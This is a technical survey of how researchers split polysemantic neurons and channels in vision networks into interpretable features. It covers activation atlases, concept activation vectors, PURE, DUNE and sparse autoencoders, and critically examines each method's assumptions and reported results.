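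A researcher also has to decide what to factor. Factoring the activations gives groups that describe what the layer detected, but a channel can fire strongly without affecting the classification. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* suggests factoring the gradients to find what would change the network's output, or the attributions (estimates of how much each activation contributed to the output) to find what produced it. These choices can put the same channels into different groups.

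### A map of a million activation vectors

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* covers many photographs at once by averaging similar activation vectors:

1. Run one million random ImageNet training photographs through GoogLeNet and keep the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
2. Use UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar vectors close together, to lay the vectors out as points on a flat map.
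3. Draw a grid over the map and average the original activation vectors in each cell.
4. Optimise one image for each average, using the objective that rewards the angle.

The atlas of mixed4c shows animal heads in the top left. The cells below them show fur, then legs and feet on different kinds of ground, then bare ground, and then beaches and water. Text, people and fruit have their own regions. Each cell is also labeled with the class it supports most, and the water cells support sea animals such as starfish even though their pictures contain no animals.

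An atlas doesn't require choosing weights by hand, because each cell averages combinations of channels that real photographs produced. However, the average itself may be a combination that no photograph produced.

### When sand and water merge

In mixed4c, sand and water appear in separate pictures, and both strongly support the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, a single picture shows sand and water together. The atlas article interprets this as a new concept forming out of old ones, but the combined picture could have other causes.

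Suppose sand gives the activations (10, 0) and water gives (0, 10). A cell that contains equal numbers of sand patches and water patches has the average (5, 5). So does a cell in which every patch is half sand and half water. The two cells produce the same picture, but only in the first did averaging create the mixture. Comparing the individual vectors with their average shows which case applies. Their cosine similarity to the average is 0.71 for every vector in the first cell and 1 in the second.

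The layer may still represent sand and water separately even if every vector contains both. A position in mixed5b covers more of the photograph than one in mixed4c, so on a beach it will often include both sand and water. Its vector is then the sum of a sand part and a water part, as in the black-and-white mosaic. A photograph of a desert would help to test this, since it should produce only the sand part. If deserts and open sea both excite the same direction, the layer has probably merged sand and water.

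There is some reason to expect concepts to really merge this late in the network. Fel and colleagues argue that a classifier has to bring photographs of one class together by its final layer, and that different concepts blend in the process. Mixed5b comes just before the class scores, and recognizing a sandbar requires both sand and water. The atlas picture is consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it.

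The researchers did test the network's behaviour for another mixture in mixed5b, an atlas cell that seemed to combine a baseball's red stitching with a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". Patches based on this and similar comparisons changed the answer to the intended class in about two out of five photographs. Averaging in the atlas can't explain these changes, because the atlas isn't part of the network's input. However, the researchers chose comparisons that looked promising. The stitching and the mouth also look alike, so they could be two facets of one feature rather than two unrelated features.

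### What an atlas can leave out

Averaging can also hide a feature. If a cell contains 95 fur patches at (10, 0) and 5 wheel patches at (0, 10), its average is (9.5, 0.5), and the picture will show fur. A finer grid might put the wheels in a separate cell. The researchers warn that the wrong grid size can hide important features, and in some of their atlases the grid gets finer as the reader zooms in.

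The layout also causes problems because it reduces hundreds of dimensions to two. Vectors in the same cell may not be close in activation space, and different UMAP settings can produce a different map. Clustering the original vectors would avoid the two-dimensional layout, but the researchers tried k-means and two other clustering methods and found the pictures less interpretable. That judgement was subjective, and the pictures they found easier to interpret aren't necessarily more accurate.

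An atlas also depends on the sample of photographs. It can't show a learned feature or a combination that never occurs in the sample. The people in the mixed4c atlas have fairly uniform skin colour, and the researchers suspect this reflects the training data. A larger sample from the same source doesn't solve this. In their experience 100,000 vectors were often enough, so the choice of dataset probably matters more than going up to a million.

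Each patch also belongs to only one cell. An atlas may therefore need four cells to show every pairing of two kinds of ground with two kinds of animal leg, while NMF can represent each pairing by adding a ground group to a leg group. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* acknowledges that averaging loses this structure and suggests that matrix factorisation might help recover it.

### Directions learned from labelled examples

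With NMF and the atlas, the researcher has to work out what each picture means. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, instead start with a concept, such as "striped", and find a direction for it. They collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, record a layer's activations on both, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The *concept activation vector* (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

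To measure whether a class such as "zebra" depends on the concept, they calculate the fraction of zebra photographs for which a small step along the CAV would raise the network's "zebra" score. They can also optimise an image for a CAV, and their images for knitted texture and corgis resemble the intended concepts.

Kim and colleagues flatten the whole convolutional layer to compute a CAV, so each channel has a separate weight at every position and the CAV isn't quite a weighted sum of channels. Stripes on the left of a photograph can count differently from stripes on the right. In mixed4c, a CAV has 14 × 14 × 512, or 100,352, weights. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) finds that CAVs depend on where concepts appear, and that CAVs for one concept can be inconsistent between layers.

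With so many weights, a classifier can separate almost any two small sets of photographs. Kim and colleagues used only 30 photographs per concept in one experiment, and note that even a random set produces a CAV. They therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This test removed a "dotted" CAV in mixed4a that had seemed important for zebras.

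The test can't remove a mixture that appears in the examples every time. When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the three most similar showed pinstripes. The photographs of CEOs presumably contained a lot of suits, so the direction for "CEO" partly encodes clothing.

### Can a combination inherit the mixing of its channels?

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) raise a more general objection in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*. A concept vector is a linear combination of units, so if the units are polysemantic, the vector is likely to be polysemantic too. They direct this objection at methods that discover concepts without labels, and separately criticize CAVs for requiring someone to assemble the examples. But a CAV also combines units, so the first objection should apply to it as well.

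*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) found that one candidate vector in Inception V3, a successor to GoogLeNet, responded to several unrelated features. The paper attributes this to superposition. To separate the features, it drops the requirement that vectors be at right angles.

Combining mixed channels can still isolate a single feature, though, if the weights make the unwanted features cancel. In the cat and car example, (0.8, −0.6) isolates cats. O'Mahony and colleagues' own concept vectors are also combinations of units.

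For a CAV, that depends largely on the negative examples. One simple classifier uses the direction from the average of the negative examples to the average of the positive ones. If the positives are cats and the negatives excite neither channel, the direction is (0.8, 0.6), and a car gives 96 per cent of the reading of a cat that is represented equally strongly. If the negatives are cars, the direction becomes $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, so cats give a positive reading and cars a negative one. Kim and colleagues call CAVs trained on such contrasts relative CAVs, and use them to compare related concepts such as brown and black hair. Random photographs include some cars, but perhaps too few to affect the weights much, and someone who doesn't know about the car response has no reason to add more.

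*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) instead adjusts the CAVs after training, using concept labels to bring correlated vectors closer to right angles with each other. This may reduce the overlap, but it can't isolate both features in the cat and car example, because the directions that isolate them aren't at right angles.

The objection applies more strongly to NMF groups than to CAVs because NMF weights can't be negative. Any feature that excites a channel in the group raises the dot product, and no other channel can lower it. The strengths in $H$ can still separate two features, as they do for fur and grass, but only if each has its own group.

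### Groups that carry over to new photographs

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, later kept NMF but learned the groups from all the training photographs of one class. For a new photograph, they hold $W$ fixed and solve only for the strengths, so each group keeps the same weights across photographs.

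Zhang and colleagues also measured faithfulness by replacing the activations with the approximation $HW$, running the rest of the network, and comparing its predictions with the original ones. On ResNet50, principal components preserved the predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means clustering did worst. With 30 or more groups, the approximated network's classification accuracy fell by 2 to 5 per cent for both principal components and NMF. A faithful approximation can still mix features, as the principal components of the fur and grass table show, so they tested separately whether people could interpret the groups.

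They work in the last convolutional layer because the class score there is a linear function of the average activations, so each group has an exact weight. Fel and colleagues would expect concepts to be most blended in that layer. Their method, CRAFT, factors the activations of random crops from photographs that the network assigns to one class. If a group is hard to interpret, they take the 10 per cent of crops where it is strongest and factor those crops again in an earlier layer. Applied to the beach pictures of mixed5b, this might give separate groups for sand and water in mixed4c. That would confirm only that the earlier layer separates them, not whether the later one does.

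CRAFT averages each crop's activations over all positions before factoring them, so it can also create mixtures. A crop with sand at the bottom and water at the top becomes one vector containing both. Smaller crops would reduce this problem but might cut objects in half.

Fel and colleagues also test which groups the network uses. They multiply the strengths by random numbers between 0 and 1, pass the changed activations through the rest of the network, and calculate how much of the variation in the class score comes from each group, including its interactions with the others. They also trace groups back to pixels. In one case ResNet50 classified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, and the two most influential groups seemed to represent dirt and ski pants, both common in photographs of people shovelling.

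Fitting groups to one class can hide a channel's other meanings, though. Groups learned only from photographs of cars might include the car direction (0.6, 0.8) but no direction for cats. A cat of strength 10 would produce activations of (8, 6), which the method would interpret as a car of strength 9.6. Adding a group for the cat direction would correct this to a cat of 10 and a car of 0, but a researcher who has only looked at cars wouldn't know the group was missing.

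## Splitting one channel by the inputs that drive it

To understand channel 55 of mixed4e, it may be enough to find out what makes that one channel fire, without summarising the whole layer. If cats and cars excite it through different channels of the layer below, a researcher could trace those inputs and treat the channel as two smaller units. *PURE*, Hesse and colleagues' weight-splitting method and DUNE all work this way. An earlier method also starts from one mixed unit, but uses the activity of the rest of its layer.

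### Clustering the layer's activations

O'Mahony and colleagues worked on Mixed 7b, a late layer of Inception V3 with 2,048 channels. For each unit they took the 100 photographs that excited it most, out of 130 per ImageNet class, and averaged the layer's activations over all positions. Each photograph became a list of 2,048 numbers. From there the method has three steps:

1. Merge similar lists into clusters until the remaining clusters are further apart than a chosen distance. This sets the number of clusters.
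2. Sort the photographs again with k-means, using that number. Drop photographs that fit their cluster badly, and any cluster left with fewer than five.
3. Average the lists in each cluster and rescale the average to length one. The result is a concept vector.

Unit 35 responds to apples and to sports scenes, and the method found one vector for each. The image optimised for the unit itself was unreadable, but the image for the apple vector showed round shapes with a hollow for the stem, and the image for the sports vector showed large green squares like playing fields. The method also split unit 5 into peacocks and vans, and unit 27 into toilet rolls and the faces of one breed of dog.

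The number of concepts depends partly on the chosen distance. Unit 1 responds to underwater scenes. At a distance between about 14 and 17, it has two clusters, one of general underwater scenes and one of scuba divers, but above 17 it has only one.

To check the vectors, the researchers showed eight people images that scored highly on one vector, together with an intruder from another. Everyone found the intruder in all four questions. When asked whether a label suited a set of images, they agreed 97 per cent of the time. The vectors came from the first eight units in the layer rather than hand-picked ones, but the test was very small.

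A concept vector has a weight for every channel in the layer, so it isn't a part of the unit it came from. A photograph can score highly on the apple vector without activating unit 35 at all. Because the activations describe the whole photograph, the vector can also reflect anything that often appears beside the apples.

### Clustering what the unit receives

*PURE* replaces the layer's activations with the contributions that reach one unit from the layer below. For example, a unit with weights (2, 2, 3) might receive the inputs (3, 0, 1) from a dog image and (0, 3, 1) from a car image. Multiplying each input by its weight gives contributions of (6, 0, 3) for the dog and (0, 6, 3) for the car. Both add up to 9, so the unit's output is the same for the two images even though the contributions differ.

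Contributions also leave out parts of the photograph that don't affect the unit. In one of the paper's examples, a unit responds to vegetation on the horizon, and some of its top photographs also contain aeroplanes or boats. These objects change the layer's activations, so clustering by activations puts similar horizons in different clusters. But a channel that detects aeroplanes contributes nothing to the unit if its weight into the unit is zero.

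The method uses the 100 photographs that excite a unit most. For each one, it computes each earlier unit's contribution as that unit's activation times the gradient, which is the weight when a weighted sum connects the layers. K-means then sorts the 100 lists of contributions into clusters. For a new photograph, the method calculates the contributions again and picks the cluster whose average is closest. The researchers call the clusters "virtual" neurons because the network still has only one mixed unit, and the clusters only indicate which of its meanings is probably active.

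The researchers tested this on the second-to-last layer of three ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. One unit split into lipstick and boars, and another into printed letters and orcas. To score the clusters, the researchers cropped each photograph to the part that mattered for the unit and measured distances between the crops in CLIP, a separate network that places similar pictures near each other. Good clusters have small distances within them and large distances between them. Clusters based on contributions scored better than clusters based on activations in all three networks, with two, three, four or five clusters. They scored nearly as well as clusters made directly from the cropped pictures with DINOv2, another vision network.

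Only a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 units separated much better when divided, so the researchers concluded that most units have one meaning. O'Mahony and colleagues found some mixing in most of the units they examined in Inception V3. The two studies used different networks and different definitions of a mixed unit, so their counts don't really conflict.

The failures have different causes. Unit 1177 seems to have three meanings, which k-means with two clusters forced into two groups. For units 614 and 1055, many top photographs came from a single class (lacewings and buckeyes, respectively), and their contributions were so alike that they dominated the clustering. Unit 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP places the dogs and the windmills far apart, so a method that correctly kept them together would score worse, because the score is based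 on how much the pictures differ to CLIP, not to the network being studied.

### Rewriting the weights

Virtual units don't exist in the network, so they can't be optimised for directly or switched off. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the weights so that one channel became several. They worked in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 and used the class labels of the training photographs to find channels worth splitting.

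A channel matters for a class if it supplies more than 3 per cent of the class score's attribution on at least three-quarters of that class's photographs. A channel that matters for at least two classes is a candidate, but it could still detect one thing that the classes share, as it might for two breeds of dog. So the researchers average the contributions from the layer below for each class, and treat the channel as mixed if the cosine similarity between the averages is under 0.5. Channel 1660, which matters for digital clocks and cauliflowers, only just qualifies with a similarity of 0.47.

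The split makes three copies of the channel:

- The first copy loses the inputs that mainly serve the second class.
- The second copy loses the inputs that mainly serve the first class.
- The third copy keeps only the inputs that serve neither class in particular.

The first two copies both contain the shared inputs, so adding these copies would count those inputs twice. The network therefore subtracts the third copy. For the unit with weights (2, 2, 3), the copies have weights (2, 0, 3), (0, 2, 3) and (0, 0, 3). On the dog image, their outputs are 9, 3 and 3, and 9 + 3 − 3 gives the original 9.

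Across all qualifying channels, the copy meant for a class reached 114 per cent of the original activation for one class and 125 per cent for the other. The copy meant for the other class gave −9 and −21 per cent respectively, and the third copy stayed near zero. A copy can exceed the original because it lacks some inputs that reduced the channel's activation. Optimised images for the two copies of channel 1660 separated clocks from cauliflowers better than before, although the clock image still contained traces of cauliflower.

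These are good numbers, but they come only from channels whose two classes already had dissimilar contributions. The method also handles only two concepts at a time and needs a class label for each, so it has no obvious way to split a channel that mixes two textures found in many classes.

### DUNE step by step

Bağcı and colleagues removed the need for labels. Their method, DUNE (ELUDe in an earlier version of the paper), can split a unit into any number of subunits:

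1. Collect the places where the unit fires most strongly. Every position in every photograph counts separately, so one photograph can appear several times.
2. For each place, record the vector $q$ of inputs from the layer below and multiply each input by the unit's weight for it. This gives the contribution vector $c=W\odot q$, where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.
3. Rescale every contribution vector to length one, so that the clustering depends on which inputs drove the unit and not on how strongly.
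4. Cluster the vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points. It finds the number of clusters itself and leaves stray points out.
5. Average the vectors in each cluster to get its typical pattern of contributions.
6. Divide up the unit's weights. If one cluster relies on an input clearly more than the others do, its subunit gets the whole weight. Otherwise the subunits share the weight equally.
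7. Add the subunits together to recover the original unit.

If HDBSCAN finds only one cluster, the unit stays as it is.

For the unit with weights (2, 2, 3), the first input serves only the dog cluster and the second only the car cluster. The third contributes 3 in both cases, so the subunits share its weight. They end up with (2, 0, 1.5) and (0, 2, 1.5):

| Image | Inputs | Dog subunit | Car subunit | Sum |
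|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 0, 1) | 7.5 | 1.5 | 9 |
| car | (0, 3, 1) | 1.5 | 7.5 | 9 |

Each subunit still responds a little to the wrong image because of the shared input. Unlike the split in ResNet-50, this one doesn't require subtracting an extra copy.

The sum is exact for every possible image, including images that played no part in the clustering. If the subunits' weights $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(K)}$ add up to $W$, then

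$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}w^{(k)}\cdot q=\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}w^{(k)}\Big)\cdot q=W\cdot q$$

whatever $q$ is. If the unit has a bias, adding it once after the sum keeps the total right.

Splitting a channel into subunits works only before the nonlinearity. Suppose two subunits read 5 and −3. Their sum is 2, and ReLU leaves it at 2. Applying ReLU to each subunit first gives 5 and 0, which add up to 5. The network therefore has to add the subunits before it applies ReLU. An image can strongly excite one subunit while the channel outputs zero, if another subunit is negative enough to cancel it, so an image optimised for a subunit may not activate the channel.

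But a split can be exact without being meaningful. Dividing (2, 2, 3) into (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 3) gives readings of 3 and 6 for the dog image, which also add up to 9, yet neither part means anything. When Bağcı and colleagues tried random splits on a real network, the results were barely more interpretable than the original units, so any substantial gain has to come from the clusters.

### How DUNE compares with sparse autoencoders

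Sparse autoencoders also replace mixed units with a larger set, but they learn directions that only approximate the original activations. Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with several kinds of sparse autoencoders on DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and keeps an activation vector for each. The layer they studied has 768 neurons, and most methods expanded it to eight times as many units.

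They measured interpretability in three ways. In the first, three vision-language models were given the nine images that most activated each of two units and chose the more coherent set. The second, the C-Score, is the average similarity, in the original layer's representation, between the 100 images that most activate a unit. The third, SIM@1, measures how well a one-concept label for a unit predicts the unit's activation on new images, including those that activate it weakly. They also measured faithfulness by putting each method's reconstruction back into the network. R² is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction preserves.

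| Method | Judges' win rate | C-Score | SIM@1 | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 42.8% | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Semi-NMF | 78.1% | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.3% | 57.2% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 27.3% | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% | 99.97% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 55.8% | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 57.0% | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DUNE | 66.9% | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

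The judges most often preferred Semi-NMF, a version of NMF that allows negative weights in its groups, but it lost 6 percentage points of accuracy. The JumpReLU autoencoder was nearly exact but harder to interpret than the original neurons. Only DUNE did well on both accuracy and interpretability.

These results come from DUNE's own designers, and some of their choices affect the comparison. DUNE reads the layer's 3,072 inputs, while the autoencoders see only its 768 outputs. This difference can't fully explain DUNE's advantage, because a transcoder, which learns to predict the outputs from the same 3,072 inputs, scored only 35.8 on the C-Score and 17.2 on SIM@1. The C-Score is also biased towards directions built from the layer's activations, because it compares those same activations. When the researchers clustered the activations and used the cluster centres as directions, the C-Score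 rose to about 80, well above DUNE's, but SIM@1 was only 25.7 and the judges preferred DUNE.

Most of the autoencoders describe a patch with a few active directions. Nearly all of DUNE's subunits are active to some degree, some with negative values, so a researcher has more to read to explain one patch. DUNE also splits each neuron separately, and subunits from different neurons may encode the same concept.

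DUNE's lead varied from one network to another. On a vision transformer trained with labels, it won 79 per cent of the judges' comparisons and had the highest C-Score, though one autoencoder did slightly better on SIM@1. On ConvNeXtV2, the only convolutional network tested, DUNE came fourth of six in the judges' comparisons. Its SIM@1 was 18.5, against 18.2 for the original channels and 33.0 for the best autoencoder. This suggests that DUNE may not work well on GoogLeNet, which is also convolutional, but the evidence comes from only one layer of one network.

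On language models, too, the ranking depended on the test. In one layer of Gemma 3 270M, DUNE's subunits best predicted how strongly a unit would fire. But when a judge had to find the odd passage among four that activated a unit, DUNE scored 20.8 per cent, barely above the original neurons' 20.3 per cent. Its score rose to 38.3 per cent when the test used only passages that activated a subunit to at least three-quarters of its maximum, so the subunits' weaker activations seem much harder to interpret.

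Explicit subunits are most useful for removing something specific from a model's output. Bağcı and colleagues tried to stop LLaVA-OneVision, a model that writes captions, from mentioning one object in a photograph, such as a cake. They set to zero all the subunits that pushed the model towards mentioning the object. This removed the object from 69 per cent of captions and kept 56 per cent of the other objects. Zeroing whole neurons instead removed the object from only 19 per cent of captions and kept 78 per cent of the other objects.

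Stronger interventions on whole neurons removed more, so it's fairer to compare each method at its best setting. Multiplying the two percentages gives a score of 39 for DUNE, 32 for the best autoencoder and 23 for the original neurons. The researchers tried 45 settings per method on the same captions, which inflates all three scores.

### When two concepts take the same route

*PURE*, DUNE, and Hesse and colleagues all assume that different concepts reach a unit through different inputs. *PURE* supports this with maps of the contributions, in which some mixed units show clearly separate groups. The later methods cite earlier work for the assumption, and success on units that separate well doesn't show how often the assumption holds.

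Splitting a channel by its inputs can fail if the layer below is also mixed. In the earlier example, cat is at (0.8, 0.6) and car is at (0.6, 0.8). If a unit above those two channels has weights (1, 1), a cat of strength 10 gives it the inputs (8, 6) and a car of strength 10 gives it (6, 8), so it outputs 14 for both. The two contribution vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so Hesse and colleagues would treat the unit as a detector of one concept and not split it.

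DUNE might still find two clusters if the points were tightly packed. But giving each cluster the input it relies on more would produce the subunits (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the two mixed channels below. The cat subunit would have a value of 8 for the cat and 6 for the car. Sharing both weights equally would be worse because the two subunits would be identical.

A better split exists, and it is also exact. The weights (4, −3) and (−3, 4) add up to (1, 1):

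| Image | Inputs | Weights (4, −3) | Weights (−3, 4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (8, 6) | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| car | (6, 8) | 0 | 14 | 14 |

DUNE can't find it, because cancelling the other concept requires a subunit with a negative weight where the original weight was positive. DUNE gives each subunit all of a weight, an equal share of it, or none, so it can't produce one. This limit comes from DUNE's rule for dividing the weights, not from the requirement that the subunits' weights add up to the original.

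One DUNE experiment suggests that real units share inputs between concepts. A setting controls how clearly one cluster must lead before it gets a whole weight, and DUNE normally chooses it separately for each neuron. When the researchers fixed it so that every weight went to a single subunit, the C-Score fell to 50, compared with 62 to 65 at all the other fixed values they tried. That drop would be surprising if each concept had its own inputs, but SIM@1 hardly changed, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

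Channel 55 may be a hard case for the same reason. It takes its inputs from mixed4d, the layer where GoogLeNet spreads its car feature over channels that mainly detect dogs. Tracing the contributions back another layer, to the clean car detector in mixed4c, might separate cars more easily. *PURE* suggests clustering whole circuits in future work, but none of these methods does so yet. None of the four papers tests GoogLeNet.

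Clustering a channel's inputs can also mistakenly split one feature in two. GoogLeNet's dog-head channel receives left-facing and right-facing heads through separate pathways, so clustering its inputs could easily give a subunit for each. These subunits would reasonably describe how the channel works, but it would be wrong to count the channel as a mixture of two features.

### Concepts missing from the top images

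All four methods also depend on which images they cluster. Suppose the unit with weights (2, 2, 3) also responds weakly to bicycles, whose inputs (1, 1, 0) give a reading of 4. If the top images are all dogs and cars, with readings of 9, no cluster will contain bicycles. DUNE still gives the exact total for a bicycle, but the dog subunit and the car subunit each read 2. *PURE* assigns every new photograph to an existing cluster, so it classifies the bicycle as a dog or a car.

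The method can also discard a concept that appears among the top images. Three of the photographs for unit 35 in Inception V3 showed a net-like pattern, and the clustering put them in their own group. O'Mahony and colleagues dropped this group because it had fewer than five images. They acknowledge that their results depend on the data they cluster.

DUNE uses patches from much further down the list. Its main experiment sampled two patches from each of about 1.3 million training photographs and kept the 400,000 (about 15%) that activated a neuron most. With 60,000 patches, it found about half as many subunits, and SIM@1 was 28.6 instead of 34.1. The extra subunits may be weaker concepts that the smaller set missed. But HDBSCAN required at least 1,000 patches per cluster in both cases, so the larger set could form more clusters simply because it had more patches. Any concept with fewer than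 1,000 patches would still count as noise.

Even in the larger set, the correlation between a subunit's activation and its one-concept label averages only about 0.34 (a SIM@1 of 34.1), so the label accounts for roughly 12 per cent of the variation. Some of the unexplained variation must come from the separate network that estimates whether the concept is present. The rest could come from concepts that never reached the top images, or from inputs that the subunits still share.

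## Sparse autoencoders applied to image models

Unlike *PURE*, DUNE and the other splitting methods, which work on one unit at a time, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on the whole activation vector. It rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. For the code that stores six features on four neurons, a successful SAE would find all six directions from examples of the neurons' activations, without information about which neurons each feature uses.

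### How the autoencoder separates features

Researchers train an SAE on activation vectors from a network whose own weights stay fixed. The encoder takes an activation vector $h$ and computes a strength for each entry $i$ in the dictionary:

$$f_i=\text{ReLU}\big(u_i\cdot(h-b)+c_i\big).$$

The decoder multiplies each entry's direction $d_i$, which has length one, by that strength and adds the results:

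$$\hat h=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i.$$

Training adjusts the encoder weights $u_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the constants $b$ and $c_i$ to minimise

$$L=\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, which favours using few entries. If the directions could have any length, training could reduce the penalty without using fewer entries, by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions. Researchers call each dictionary entry an SAE feature, though the loss doesn't require an entry to match a property of the input.

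The encoder and decoder can use different directions for the same feature. In the cat and car example, the decoder can rebuild a cat along (0.8, 0.6) while the encoder measures its strength along (0.8, −0.6), so the car doesn't affect the measurement.

The penalty also distinguishes between dictionaries that fit equally well under NMF. A dictionary containing just the two mixed channels, (1, 0) and (0, 1), reconstructs every cat and car perfectly, as does the dictionary of cat and car directions. But a cat of strength 10 has strengths of 8 and 6 in the first dictionary, a total of 14, and a total of only 10 in the second. Since both have zero reconstruction error, the penalty favors the second dictionary, which separates the features.

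The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. For a single feature of true strength $s$, the loss is smallest at $f=s-\lambda/2$, so with $\lambda=2$ the SAE outputs 9 for a strength of 10 and 0 for a strength of 1. A common variant, TopK, avoids this by dropping the penalty, keeping the $k$ largest strengths and setting the rest to zero. But without the penalty, the loss no longer favors a smaller total, so with $k=2$ it doesn't favor cat and car over the two mixed channels.

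The dictionary usually has more entries than the layer has neurons, to make room for features in superposition, but it still can't separate every combination of them. In the four-neuron code, an encoder might use the direction (1, 1, −1, −1) for feature 12 and the matching pattern for each of the others. When features 12 and 34 appear together at equal strength, this encoder would output zero for every feature, as if the patch were empty.

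In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues made the method prominent by applying it to a one-layer language model. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and mainly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features. They kept the encoder simple because a more powerful method might recover features that the model itself can't access.

### Curve detectors that no single neuron showed

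Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied SAEs to five early layers of GoogLeNet. The dictionaries had twice as many entries as neurons in conv2d0, four times as many in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet training image, favouring those with large activations because most positions show background and produce small activations. Each SAE trained on 5 billion activation vectors, counting repeats.

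Curve detectors make a good test because earlier researchers had studied them closely, measuring how each neuron responded to artificial curves with a range of orientations and radii. They found a family of neurons tuned to different orientations, with gaps where no neuron responded. Gorton ran the same test on SAE features in mixed3b. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves in the gaps. The plots show several of these new detectors, but the paper gives no total.

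The new detectors are good evidence that a layer can represent a feature that no single neuron detects. Drawn curves test a detector more strictly than the photographs that activate it most, because the researcher controls the curve's orientation and can see at which orientations the detector stops responding.

SAEs also split several neurons that were hard to interpret into separate features. Neuron 44 of conv2d1, which earlier researchers couldn't categorise, split into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast, and striped patterns. A boundary detector in mixed3b that responded more strongly when there was fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one.

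Gorton's most detailed case is neuron 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. Of the three SAE features with the largest weights on this neuron, two each responded to one of the curves, and the third responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features grew. The cat and car arithmetic would predict this if the double-curve feature were a copy of the mixed neuron, because representing a single curve with a mixed direction requires more activation.

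Gorton calls the paper a very early report and doesn't claim to have tested how typical these examples are. To save computation, Gorton trained the SAEs for mixed3a and mixed3b on only one of each layer's parallel branches, but later found, using an SAE trained on all of mixed3b, that many features probably spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight on the branch in the main study, so the single-branch SAEs will have missed features. Gorton also ran a preliminary SAE on mixed4e but reports only how its features spread over the branches, not what happened to channel 55.

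### Optimising images for SAE features

An SAE feature is a number computed from activations, so a researcher can optimise an image for it, just as for a channel. Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared optimising for features with optimising for channels in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it over many time-steps. They used a version fine-tuned on pictures in various artistic styles and an SAE that other researchers had trained on one of its layers.

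A feature can play different roles early and late in the denoising, so they picked up to three time-steps at which it was most often among the strongest. For each one they optimised the compressed form of the image that the generator works on, for 100 steps. The starting image came from the generator itself, running with the target channel or feature artificially strengthened. They discuss four cases in detail:

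| Target | Optimised images | Dataset examples | Highest activation | Normal activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw channel 25 | eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur | dogs, cats and bears | 14.3 | 3 to 5 |
| raw channel 1214 | butterfly shapes at one time-step, noise at two | include a butterfly picture | 11.7 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| SAE feature 9984 | strokes running from top left to bottom right | varied subjects with a diagonal composition | 10.6 | at most 3 to 4 |
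| SAE feature 10331 | a human figure at two of three time-steps | human figures in various styles | 6.7 | – |

Feature 9984 is the best example of why optimised images are useful. Its dataset examples share no object or texture, and someone looking only at them might not notice the diagonal. The diagonal appears in the optimised images for every starting seed and at every time-step the researchers tried.

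Four features chosen for discussion can't establish how often SAE features are clearer than raw channels. The researchers write that most raw channels gave unclear pictures and many SAE features gave clear ones, but they give no counts. They had tuned their settings on the first 30 channels and the first 30 features. If only a quarter of SAE features were clear, two picked at random would both be clear one time in sixteen, but two chosen as case studies could easily both be clear. An appendix adds features for cables, roses, waterfall foam and an inward perspective, which shows that the clear features vary in kind but not how common they are.

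### A mixed direction or a runaway optimiser

The pictures for channel 25 may contain fragments because the channel responds to several unrelated features. Alternatively, the optimiser may have pushed the channel to a level it never reaches on ordinary images, about three times the top of its normal range. A picture made at that level reveals little about the channel's usual role. Szokalski and Modrzejewski combine the two explanations, calling the results "adversarial maxima of polysemantic directions".

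The second explanation can't be enough on its own, because SAE feature 9984 also reached more than two and a half times its normal maximum and its pictures stayed clear.

Mixing isn't the only possible explanation for the difference, because the raw channels and SAE features were visualised with different settings. The raw channels got a penalty on differences between neighbouring values and a blurred gradient. The SAE features got neither, but had a penalty that kept the compressed image's average and spread close to their usual values. Each group got the settings that looked best for it, which is fair, but it means the SAE wasn't the only thing that changed. SAE feature 14 shows how much settings can matter. With weak regularisation its picture was a muddy texture, but with stronger random shifts and rotations it showed cables, which also appear in the feature's dataset examples. Someone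 who had seen only the first picture might have concluded that the feature was a mixture.

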